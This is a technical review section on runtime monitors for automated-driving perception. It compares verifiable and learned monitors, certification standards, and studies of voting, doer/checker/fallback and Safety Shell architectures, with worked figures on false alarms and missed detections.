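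Thresholds can also vary with conditions. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, train a monitor that produces readable rules about when a detector is reliable, based on weather, street type, time of day and image contrast. They judge it on both the hazards it prevents and availability, the car's ability to continue its mission. They report that, on their driving data, it improves safety more than existing monitors do while maintaining availability. Engineers could use such rules to make the monitor more cautious at night without causing needless stops on clear days.

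Engineers can choose a threshold for a real fleet by running the monitor in shadow mode, where it logs alarms but cannot brake. They can then replay the recordings at different thresholds and count the false-alarm episodes. They need about 30,000 hours without a needless emergency stop to show with 95% confidence that a setting causes fewer than one in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day can collect that many hours in three days.

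Missed errors are much harder to count. At one dangerous miss per 1,000 hours, the same recordings contain only about 30 misses, too few to reliably tell a monitor that catches 90% from one that catches 97%. A team that tunes its monitor on fleet data alone will see the benefit of fewer false alarms within days, but may not notice for months that the monitor is missing more pedestrians. The team can create more test cases by deleting real pedestrians from the model's output in recorded drives, although the monitor may catch these more easily than the model's natural misses.

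Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened after an alarm, because the alarm never makes the car brake. Simulations with ghost objects can provide some of that information, and track tests can measure how often each fallback brings the car to a safe stop. The logs should include the distance and speed of the vehicle behind at every false alarm, so that engineers can estimate which needless stops would have caused a crash.

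## Should the monitor be simple enough to verify or capable enough to see?

Adjusting a monitor's threshold trades missed pedestrians against false alarms. A monitor that interprets the scene better can reduce both, but the best software for this uses large neural networks, and engineers can't yet prove much about them. Designers therefore have to decide how much capability to give up for a monitor they can verify.

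The argument for verification starts from the limits of testing. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August 2026, but Jackson and colleagues point out that any change to the software invalidates the count.

A proof can cover every input, but the work required grows quickly. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took some 200,000 lines of proof and 25–30 person-years. Easier proofs wouldn't be enough for perception, because a learned network has no written specification to prove it against.

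### The three-way conflict

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing. A tolerant one intervenes only when carrying on would be dangerous, and a sensitive one prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor, which interprets the sensor data itself, can't have all three properties.

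Their main example is lidar in falling snow. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when a certain share of the lidar points are dangerously close. With a low threshold, snowflakes will stop the car on an empty road. With a threshold of 10%, the monitor will miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10% of the points. A filter that separates snowflakes from motorcycles would solve this, but it would bring back the complexity the designer was trying to avoid.

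Existing designs fit the pattern. Automatic emergency braking may act too late to prevent a crash, so it isn't sensitive in this sense. A Responsibility-Sensitive Safety check that uses the car's full perception system can be both tolerant and sensitive, but nobody can verify that system. The lidar detector in Perception Simplex probably comes closest to having all three properties, though only in clear weather.

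Jackson's team writes that the conflict seems inevitable but doesn't prove that it is. The conflict also depends on the surroundings. A simple lidar check might well be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive enough in a warehouse with a flat floor and no snow, but a city street in winter is much harder.

### Evidence that a small program can check

The team's answer is Certified Control, described earlier, in which the main system has to submit evidence that its next action is safe. The design relies on checking a solution, which is often much easier than finding one. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. The evidence is a certificate containing the proposed action, the signed sensor readings and, where needed, a statement of what the readings show. The monitor checks the certificate before the action goes ahead, so the design is an inline gate.

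For driving straight on, the main system filters out the snow with any algorithm it likes and selects lidar points from the remaining data. The monitor then runs three tests:

- Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the full width and height of the car's path.
- No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

These tests work because a lidar reading from 30 m away shows that nothing blocked the beam for 30 m. Suppose the limit on horizontal gaps is 20 cm, and a pedestrian 50 cm wide is standing within the stopping distance. Every beam that hits the pedestrian returns a reading that is too close. The certificate fails the distance test if the main system includes those readings, and it fails the gap test if the main system omits them, because that leaves a gap of at least 50 cm. A snowflake blocks only a beam or two, so the main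 system can leave those readings out without creating too large a gap.

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that their code carries out these tests correctly. For rows of up to about 100 points, they also used an automatic solver to check the geometric step, that any object wider than the largest gap must block at least one of the selected beams.

### Confetti, cables and lane markings

The team tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. Despite the confetti, the monitor accepted certificates when the path was clear. The researchers then altered the main system so that its snow filter wrongly deleted thin obstacles, represented by plastic cables standing in for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificates. These are demonstrations, without rates of missed errors or false alarms.

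The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the main system's part has 2,162. Of those 2,162 lines, 2,064 belong to two general-purpose libraries, and only 98 build the certificate. But a conventional monitor that filtered snow itself would also depend on those libraries, and someone would have to verify them.

Lane markings were harder to check. The main system submits a camera image and its estimate of the lane lines. The monitor tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses classical image processing to look for matching paint. On recorded drives with the driver-assistance software openpilot, it caught several wrong estimates, which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. But it also rejected certificates when the paint was faded or other cars hid it. The check took 0.18 s on average on a laptop, in which time a car at 20 m/s travels 3.6 m. The team has not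 proved the monitor's 325 lines of code correct.

Sunlight on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line. To catch this, the researchers added lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground, and the monitor correctly rejected a line of tape raised on a platform. But it had to rely on the main system's estimate of where the ground was, because finding the ground takes an algorithm too complex to verify easily. So the three-way conflict starts to return once the monitor has to check more than empty space.

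Even the lidar certificate has limits. It can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it rules out only obstacles that exceed both a minimum width and a minimum height. Lidar rows 1 degree apart are 44 cm apart at a distance of 25 m, so a person lying in the road could fit between them. The certificate also needs reflections from beyond the stopping distance. On an open road, a level beam may hit nothing and return no reading, and the main system would then need other evidence that the road is clear.

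A bug in the main system can also cause a needless stop, because the monitor rejects a safe action that lacks a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues assume that the main system can justify its actions with evidence, which is hard for an end-to-end network that turns sensor data directly into steering.

### What a learned monitor can recognise

One argument for learned monitors is that geometry alone can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock. Braking hard for a bag on a motorway is dangerous, and so is driving into a rock. Waymo uses an AI-based validation layer, which suggests that at least one large operator considers a learned check worthwhile.

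Learned monitors can also test rules that engineers would struggle to write as code. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, let engineers define a concept with reference pictures. A pretrained network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers, such that similar scenes get similar numbers. The monitor does the same with the current camera image and measures the distance to the nearest reference. If z_t is the embedding of the current image and z_g that of a reference picture, the concept is present when

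$$\min_{g} \lVert z_t - z_g \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Temporal logic then combines such concepts into rules about time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In one example, the reference pictures show an object that a robot's gripper has not yet grasped, and the rule is that the object must always remain ungrasped. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The monitor raises an alarm at the fourth frame, when the gripper has the object and the distance exceeds the threshold ε of 0.409.

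The threshold can come with a statistical guarantee. For each of, say, 99 recorded runs, engineers find the largest distance at which the concept was still present. They use the 90th smallest of these 99 values as the threshold. In at least 90% of new runs, the monitor should then recognise the concept in every frame where it is present. This holds only if the new runs resemble the recorded ones, so a guarantee from summer driving would not carry over to snow.

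Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated navigation task and on robot arms, not on cars. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true events detected. A perfect score is 1. The method scored 0.80–0.85 on individual navigation rules. It averaged 0.82 on three simulated robot-arm tasks, but scored only 0.59 on the hardest of these, sorting blocks. On recordings of real robots it averaged 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL-2B. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small vision-language model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what current models could do.

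These scores are accurate enough to track a robot's progress, but not to control a car's brakes. The method also works only if the embeddings separate the concepts that matter. A pedestrian 40 m away fills a tiny part of the image and may barely change the image's embedding.

### Unfamiliar input and model error

Unfamiliar input is only a rough proxy for model error. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how well the proxy works in the best case. They simulated a detector that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, and counted how many of the model's errors it would catch.

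The 54 tests paired each of three standard sets of small images with nine kinds of unfamiliar input, and ran each pairing on two networks. The unfamiliar images showed new types of object, had changes such as blur, or had been manipulated to fool the network. With new types of object, where the network can't be right, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in the median test, because the network also failed on familiar images. It missed a larger share with changed or manipulated images.

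The detector also rejected many correct outputs. As the team brightened photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Someone has to decide how much brightening makes a photograph "unfamiliar". Rejecting everything from the 80% step onwards would discard four correct outputs for each error caught at that step.

The 7% may be optimistic for a car, because these tests contained far more unfamiliar images than ordinary driving does. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. If half the images are unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 95% of the errors. If only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, it catches 17%, because most errors now occur on familiar images.

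Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether they scored them on detecting unfamiliar images or actual errors, so a buyer who picks the monitor that best detects unfamiliar images may not get the one that catches the most errors. The experiments covered only image classification, but the argument doesn't depend on the task.

### Three monitors and a runway

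In their April 2026 study, Dario and colleagues tested this proxy on an object detector, alongside the other two monitors in the serial design described earlier.

The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network that the team trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box whose overlap with the correct box was below 0.7, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.5. By this standard, 20.2% of the outputs were wrong.

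The paper gives every result as a share of all images. Dividing by the number of wrong or right outputs makes the monitors easier to judge.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar image | 20% | 19% |
| Signs of model error | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected a random fifth of the images would catch a fifth of the errors. On these images, the tests for unfamiliarity and operating conditions did barely better than that, although the operating-conditions test has a separate purpose: to keep the system within its approved limits. Only the test for signs of model error clearly separated wrong outputs from right ones.

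Dario and colleagues stress that the three monitors caught largely different errors. But 17.7% of the outputs that all three accepted were still wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The test for model error alone lowered the error rate to 18.1% and rejected far fewer images. The team concludes that such monitors still reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

The results changed when the researchers degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or excessive brightness. Even with the mildest noise, the unfamiliarity test rejected nearly every image, whether or not the perception model's output was correct. That is a sensible response to a failing camera, but the test is then measuring image quality and does little to identify individual errors.

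The test for model error did badly here. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor caught only 6% of these errors while rejecting 46% of the correct outputs. This is probably because the monitor examines the internal values behind each runway the network detects. If the network detects nothing, there may be nothing to examine, as with the missed pedestrian.

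A monitor can instead look for evidence that the network has found what it needs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) broke down the internal values of a runway network into 512 recurring features. Some correspond to things a person would recognise, such as runway edges and threshold markings. A simple formula then checks which of about 34 selected features are present and rejects the output if too few are. It rejects by default, and each feature it finds can only make acceptance more likely.

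The monitor separated images with a runway from images without one with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the images it was meant to reject were crops that contained none of the runway's corners. The test therefore shows that the monitor can recognise a missing runway, but doesn't show whether it can detect a runway position that is slightly wrong. An error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

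### Silent failures in simulated driving

A very simple monitor appears to do much better. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents a framework that turns written safety rules into small monitoring programs. The rule in the experiment required a pedestrian within 30 m to be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The program used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the YOLOv4 detector needed.

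The researchers ran 100 ordinary scenarios in a driving simulator and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs without any sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that someone it had been tracking had vanished. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

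The 94% detection rate mostly shows that the monitor can apply its own rule, because the team counted a run as a failure when the detector broke that same rule. The monitor also relies on the detector's output. If the detector never reports the pedestrian, as in the running example, the monitor has nothing to apply the rule to.

In both missed failures, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". A simulator can check that rule, but a car can't, because it doesn't have the true label.

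The absence of false alarms in 100 runs is also weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% per run. The paper gives no false-alarm figure for the difficult runs, where false alarms are more likely.

### Putting a number on detection

A safety argument needs an estimate of how many errors the monitor will catch in use. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains why this is hard to estimate for a monitor that has learned to detect unfamiliar situations. Engineers have no representative sample of the unfamiliar situations a car might meet, so they can't determine what share of them the monitor will detect. They can still measure its false-alarm rate on ordinary data and compare two monitors on the same test set.

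The effectiveness of a simple rule is easier to quantify. In the paper's example, half of all cases outside a system's intended use occur because the car has left Germany. A location check detects these departures 99% of the time, so it catches at least 49.5% of all cases outside the intended use. The 50% is an estimate, but experts can examine and dispute it.

This favours combining simple rules for the hazards that engineers can define with a learned monitor for some of the rest. Engineers can then base the safety argument on the risk reduction from the rules and treat anything the learned monitor catches as extra protection. However, they still have to account for all of the learned monitor's false alarms, so it may need to trigger a milder response than emergency braking.

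### What aviation certifiers accept

Aviation authorities require catastrophic failures in large passenger aircraft to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. Developers normally show this through design-time assurance, which means assessing the risk from each component's failure and developing the component with matching rigour. That approach depends on specifications and traceable code, which a neural network lacks.

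ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes run-time assurance, which lets a developer use a complex function that doesn't meet traditional aerospace standards if assured components keep its behaviour within safe bounds. Those components must themselves meet design-assurance requirements, and a learned monitor would have the same problem meeting them as the function it protects.

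Of all the documents here, this standard most clearly favours one kind of architecture, a simple verified monitor with a fallback. That fits an inline gate or a parallel monitor, but not a vote among several learned channels. Staff from the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing helped write a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the thinking behind the revision. Their involvement shows interest from a regulator and a manufacturer, but it doesn't mean the regulator will approve a particular design.

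The approach also leaves perception largely unsolved. The basic design in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* takes the machine's state as an input. An aircraft can measure its height and speed with instruments that engineers already know how to certify, but a car has no comparable instrument for detecting a pedestrian in its lane.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) deals with learned components more directly. EASA's concept paper, now in its second issue, gives guidance for two levels of machine learning: systems that assist people and systems that work together with them. According to Valentin and colleagues, it identifies the model's input, output and internal representation of the situation as things to monitor during operation. Learned monitors could contribute to all three, so this guidance gives them a larger possible role than the ASTM standard does.

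The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers the same two levels, and that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation. Neither level covers an aircraft that flies itself without human involvement.

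### Splitting a safety requirement in a car

One rule in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults, makes a simple monitor attractive, although the standard doesn't prescribe an architecture. The standard gives each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards that fall below A are rated QM, which requires only ordinary quality management. Failing to brake for a pedestrian at speed would probably be rated D, and developing a large neural network to that level is extremely difficult.

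The 2018 edition lets developers split a requirement between two parts of the system. For a requirement at level D, the options are:

| One part | The other part |
|---|---|
| D | QM |
| C | A |
| B | B |

Each part must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. In the D and QM split, the monitor and its fallback must meet level D, while the learned system can stay at QM. Engineers can then retrain the network without redoing the monitor's safety case, as long as the monitor doesn't depend on the network. This split suits an inline gate or a parallel monitor. The B and B split suits two full channels, but any learned channel must then reach level B.

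Yang and Wang suggest pairing a level B monitor with a learned component that performs a level D task. Under the standard's options, the learned component would then also need to meet level B, which is still very hard. It would also be hard to classify their monitor as independent, because it reads the detector's output.

The split also does little to address functional insufficiencies. A lidar monitor developed to level D, with flawless code and hardware, could still miss a pedestrian in fog. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this problem and requires developers to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't favour any of the three patterns. A learned monitor may help if it demonstrably catches more errors, and a formal proof helps only as far as its assumptions hold on the road.

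ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) specifically addresses AI in road vehicles. Yang and Wang read it as calling for monitoring during operation and continuous improvement over the vehicle's lifetime, with attention to how learned components behave on unfamiliar inputs. Their reading may be biased, since they were arguing that their own framework satisfies the specification. Nothing in their account suggests that the specification favors one monitor pattern over another.

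By contrast, UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, sets goals and leaves the developer to show how the product meets them (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). The developer does this in a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim to evidence. Any of the three patterns is acceptable in principle if the argument for it is sound.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and answer each one. Suppose a developer claims that a lidar monitor will detect any pedestrian in the car's path. One defeater is that fog can block the beams, and the developer could answer it by keeping the car off the road in fog. Another is that a person lying down may fit between two rows of beams, which might require a second sensor or a lower speed. For a learned monitor, the hardest defeater to answer is that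 nobody has a representative sample of the situations where the monitor will fail.

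## Studies that compare the patterns directly

The standards for automated cars do not prescribe a pattern, so developers need tests to help them choose one. Two published studies come close to comparing the patterns directly. One calculates how four designs behave as their parts fail over years of driving, and the other introduces defects into simulated cars. Both use their own names for the designs, and few of the designs exactly match one of the three patterns.

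### Four designs for a highway pilot

In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) model a system that drives on motorways without human supervision. They took their four designs from The Autonomous, an industry group that the supplier TTTech Auto started in 2019.

The voting design has three full channels with different software. Two identical voters compare the outputs and pass on one that at least two channels agree on, within a tolerance. If all three outputs differ, the voters send nothing and the car carries out a stored stop. If two channels have stopped sending output, the voters pass on the remaining channel's output unchecked.

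Two designs use a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer drives, the checker tests the doer's trajectories, and the fallback stops the car if the checker rejects one. In the channel-wise version, a single checker with its own world model tests both the doer and the fallback, and the car stops once any of the three fails. In the layered version, the doer and the fallback each have their own checker, and the doer can keep driving after the fallback fails.

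AD-EYE's supervisor uses simplified perception and continually sets limits on what the main channel may do. If the main channel breaks them, a separate fallback takes over, and nothing checks the fallback's output. The design grew out of work at KTH in Stockholm. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) asked how a car with two equal but different channels should act when they disagree. They preferred a main channel with a simpler supervisor, and required the car to reach a minimal risk condition if the supervisor fails.

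| Design | Closest pattern |
|---|---|
| Triple voting | Ensemble voting, two out of three |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | Inline gating, with one gate for both the doer and the fallback |
| Layered doer/checker/fallback | Inline gating, with a separate gate for each |
| AD-EYE | Parallel interruption |

The channel-wise design fits the patterns only loosely. Its doer sends commands to the checker and the final selector at the same time, which resembles parallel interruption. But if the checker's verdicts stop arriving, the selector triggers a stored stop, so the design behaves much like a gate that fails closed.

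### Failure rates and final states

In the model, every car starts in a working state, is never repaired, and eventually ends in a safe stop or an unsafe state. Complex parts, such as planners and checkers, fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. Simple parts, such as voters and selectors, fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and only by ceasing to produce output.

In the baseline, 87.5% of a complex part's failures are independent, and the rest come from causes that affect several complex parts at once. A failed complex part sends wrong outputs in 30% of cases and sends nothing in the rest. A stored stop succeeds 85% of the time. For the voting design, Drago and colleagues also assume that correct channels disagree too much to form a majority at a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ per hour.

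Two of the measures are safety S and reliability R at time t:

$$S(t) = 1 - P_{\text{unsafe}}(t), \qquad R(t) = 1 - P_{\text{unsafe}}(t) - P_{\text{safe}}(t)$$

S is the probability that the car has not yet reached the unsafe state, and R is the probability that it is still running. A car that stopped safely in its first hour therefore counts as safe but unreliable. The team calculated both at mission times from 5,000 to 35,000 hours, which is almost ten years at ten hours of driving a day. They also calculated how each design ends if it runs until it fails.

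| Design | Safety over the mission times | Chance of still running | Chance that the final state is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered doer/checker/fallback | 1st | 3rd | Among the lowest |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | 2nd or 3rd | 5th | 2nd |
| Voting, channels rarely disagree | 2nd or 3rd | 1st | Among the lowest |
| AD-EYE | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| Voting, medium disagreement | 5th | 2nd | Among the lowest |
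| Voting, channels often disagree | 6th | 6th | 3rd |

The layered design was the safest over the mission times. Voting kept running longest when correct channels rarely disagreed, but was the least safe and least reliable design when they often disagreed. AD-EYE most often ended in a safe stop.

The layered design's lead probably comes from how rarely it needs the stored stop, which fails 15% of the time. The car has to use the stored stop if the single checker in the channel-wise design or the supervisor in AD-EYE goes silent. In the layered design, if the checker on the doer goes silent, control passes to the fallback, which can still sense its surroundings and steer. If so, a more reliable stored stop would narrow the gap. The sensitivity tests are consistent with this, since raising the stored stop's success rate from 75% to 95% helped AD-EYE and the channel-wise design most.

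The last column measures something different from the first, so the two do not contradict each other. A design that keeps driving after a failure has more time to suffer further failures, so its final state is more often unsafe. Safety over the mission times matters more to an operator who retires or overhauls cars after a few years.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not include detection delay. A checker that takes a millisecond would score the same as one that takes two seconds, and a car that waits for the result would score the same as one that drives on. The ranking therefore can't show that blocking is safer than interrupting. AD-EYE's lower safety score reflects its unchecked fallback and its reliance on the stored stop, and does not measure whether parallel monitors react too late.

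When Drago and colleagues raised the share of failures that hit several parts at once, every design ran longer on average, because they held each part's total failure rate fixed. Suppose a car has three complex parts, each failing 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and any failure ends the drive. If all failures are independent, the car runs for 33,000 hours on average. If 20% of each part's failures instead hit all three parts together, there are fewer separate failure events, and the average rises to 38,000 hours. In a real project, a newly discovered shared weakness usually adds failures rather than replacing independent ones, so it would shorten the running time.

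The model doesn't include repair, which hides how dangerous shared failures are. With the baseline rates, independent failures have about a 17% chance of disabling at least two of the three voting channels within 35,000 hours. If a mechanic found and fixed every failed channel at the end of each ten-hour day, that chance would fall below 0.01%. The probability of a shared failure would still be about 4%, because the channels fail at the same moment and leave no time for a repair. In a well-maintained fleet, almost all double failures would therefore be shared. The absence of repair may be why the model's final states barely depend on the share of common-cause failures, although shared errors dominate the earlier voting calculations.

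Drago and colleagues assumed the disagreement rates rather than measuring them, and the rates are optimistic for perception. If the channels vote ten times a second, even the highest rate amounts to one failed vote in 360 million. In the model, a single failed vote also ends the car's working life, whereas a real car could often resend its last accepted trajectory and vote again 100 ms later. The low rates make voting look better and the single-failure rule makes it look worse, so it is hard to know where a real voting system would rank.

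A longer running time can mean that a failure has gone unnoticed. AD-EYE ran longer when the team raised the share of failed parts that send wrong outputs from 10% to 50%. This is partly because nothing checks its fallback, so the car can keep driving after the fallback has broken.

The model assumes that failures are permanent and occur at a constant rate, regardless of driving conditions. These assumptions fit a computer that stops working better than a detector that misses one pedestrian at dusk and detects the next. The model is therefore better evidence about faults than about functional insufficiencies.

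Two of the five authors work at TTTech Auto, and the parameter values draw on guidelines from The Autonomous's working group. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) reports that the group had already rated designs with a doer, a checker and a fallback as the most suitable, using qualitative criteria such as availability, simplicity and cybersecurity. The model's results give some support to that choice but don't independently confirm it. Drago and colleagues call the differences they found indicative and have not checked them against real systems.

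### How the Safety Shell chooses a channel

Perception errors are the subject of the other study, in which Hanselaar and colleagues compare their own design, the Safety Shell, with four others in simulation. The Safety Shell runs two or three full channels side by side, each able to continue the journey. Every 0.1 seconds, an arbiter tests each channel's trajectory against every channel's world model. For channel j's trajectory and channel i's world model, the risk at a future time τ is

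$$R_{ij}(\tau) = \sum_E P_{E,ij}(\tau)\,S_{E,ij}(\tau)$$

Here P is the estimated probability of a harmful event E, such as a collision, and S is its severity. Collisions with people or vehicles have a severity between 1 and 2, depending on the impact speed. The arbiter treats a risk of 0.25 or more as unreasonable.

The arbiter then calculates how long the car could keep following each trajectory before it would have to brake hard to avoid all unreasonable risk. Hanselaar and colleagues call this the last safe intervention time. It is the same idea as the time left until the latest safe moment, except that it has to hold in every world model. If there is no danger in any world model, the last safe intervention time is infinite.

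A trajectory counts as safe if it has at least 1.9 s left. The arbiter applies three rules in order:

1. If a channel that the designers prefer to the current one has a safe trajectory, and the last switch was at least two seconds ago, it switches to that channel.
2. If the current trajectory is becoming dangerous, it switches to a safe alternative, but only once the time left has fallen to that alternative's "consideration time".
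3. If no channel qualifies and the current trajectory has 0.4 s or less left, it brakes hard along the safest available path.

The consideration time gives the current channel a chance to correct itself. As a starting point for setting it, the team calculates how much earlier a car has to react if it brakes gently:

$$\tau_C = \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_i} - \frac{1}{a_L}\right)$$

Here v is the car's speed, a_i is the braking the designers prefer for channel i, and a_L is the hardest braking available. At 20 m/s, with a_i = 3.5 m/s² and a_L = 8 m/s², the result is 1.6 s. In the simulations, the consideration times were 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0 s for the first, second and third channels.

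In one simulated case, the first channel places a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second detects that they are about to cross. The first channel's trajectory has 1.6 s left, so the arbiter waits. One cycle later, the time left is 1.5 s and the first channel hasn't changed its plan, so the arbiter switches to the second channel, and the car continues without emergency braking. In the running example, the pedestrian is 40 m away and 0.75 s remains, so the arbiter would switch at once to any channel that had detected the pedestrian and planned a safe response.

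The arbiter rates a trajectory as dangerous if even one channel's world model contains the pedestrian. It doesn't count votes, so this holds even if two other channels show an empty lane. In Daruma, a related design by Fu and colleagues, a channel can also attach a reason to its plan. If one channel plans to stop and reports a red light, a channel that plans to drive on can receive a low safety score.

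### Ten planted defects

Hanselaar and colleagues built all the designs in the same simulation software, with the same kind of planner. These designs again match the patterns only approximately.

| Design | What happens when the test fails | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | There is no test | None |
| Basic checker | A second world model shows danger, and the car makes an emergency stop | Inline gating, or a fast parallel monitor |
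| Shared free space | As above, but the planner already avoids obstacles from both world models | Inline gating with free-space intersection |
| RSS with three world models | Any of the three can force the car to brake or limit its steering | Ensemble with an any-of-three rule |
| Safety Shell, two or three channels | Any world model can object, and the arbiter looks for another channel | Ensemble that selects a plan instead of voting |

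The team planted ten defects. Five were errors in a world model: a merging car that the channel wrongly predicted would stop, a missed pedestrian, a missed vehicle at a junction, and two cases of a pedestrian in the wrong place. Two were dangerous plans despite a correct world model. In the eighth, two channels each missed a different object. The last two were ghost pedestrians, one in the lane and one at a left turn. The main runs used 18 target speeds, from 8 to 25 m/s (29 to 90 km/h). A run counted towards availability if the car reached its goal in reasonable time.

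| Design | One channel misses an object: crashes / goal reached | Two channels miss it: crashes / goal reached | Ghost pedestrian in the lane: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | Not affected |
| Basic checker | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% |
| Shared free space | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% |
| RSS, three world models | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% |
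| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% |

When an object was missing from one channel, every monitored design avoided a collision. The basic checker stopped the car permanently, while the planner with shared free space drove safely past the object. RSS reached the goal only half the time because it could slow the car but had no second planner to plan a route around a pedestrian who stayed in the lane.

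When two channels missed the same object, the two-channel designs crashed in every run and the three-channel designs in none. This follows directly from the set-up, because the team planted the defect in the first two channels and left the third intact, so a car with two channels had no information about the object. The test shows that both three-channel designs act on a single correct warning. It doesn't measure how often a real third channel would see a pedestrian that the other two miss, and Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for estimating how much the channels' failures overlap.

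With the ghost pedestrian in the lane, RSS did no better with three world models than the basic checker did with two, and both braked at 8 m/s². The Safety Shell braked at only 0.2 m/s² on average and the shared free space design at 0.6 m/s², because in both a full planner could take the ghost into account. At the left turn, RSS reached the goal in 89% of runs, while the basic checker again reached it in none.

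When the first channel's planner ignored a pedestrian in its world model, the shared free space prevented the crash, but the car had to stop because it had no other full planner. The Safety Shell switched channels and continued in every run.

The two-channel Safety Shell, the study's own design, did not perform best in every scenario. When one channel missed a pedestrian and the other missed a car in the next lane, every monitored design avoided a crash, but the Safety Shell had to brake hard because each channel's plan looked dangerous in the other's world model. The design that used shared free space gave its planner both obstacles, and the car drove past them fairly comfortably.

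### Late detections

In another test, the first two channels both missed the object until the second detected it between 0.1 and 1.1 s before the expected impact. A slow monitor, like a late detection, leaves the car less time to react, so this test is the closest the study comes to examining monitor delay.

All three two-channel designs crashed less often when detection came earlier. The Safety Shell crashed less often than the basic checker at every detection time and about as often as the shared free space design. It also reached the goal more often than either. Both three-channel designs avoided every crash, but again this was because their third channel had seen the object from the start.

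The Safety Shell's advantage over the basic checker came from steering. The basic checker could only brake along the planned path, while the Safety Shell could brake along the second channel's path, which curved around the object. A car braking from speed v at a = 8 m/s² must start v/(2a) seconds before the expected impact to stop before a stationary obstacle. At the test's three speeds of 8, 17 and 25 m/s, that is 0.5, 1.1 and 1.6 s. At 25 m/s, even the earliest detection would have been too late to stop for such an obstacle. The pedestrian in the test overlapped only slightly with the car's path, so a small swerve was often enough. The benefit would probably have been smaller with a pedestrian in the middle of the lane.

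### How fair was the comparison?

Hanselaar and colleagues tested their own design against their own versions of its rivals, and some of the rules they chose affect the results. The basic checker's 0% availability is largely due to a rule that the car does not resume its journey after an emergency stop. The Safety Shell, by contrast, can return control to a channel once that channel's plan is safe again. The team acknowledges that the basic checker and the shared free space could have a similar rule, but left it out because the original descriptions didn't include one. With such a rule, the basic checker might have reached the goal whenever the ghost disappeared.

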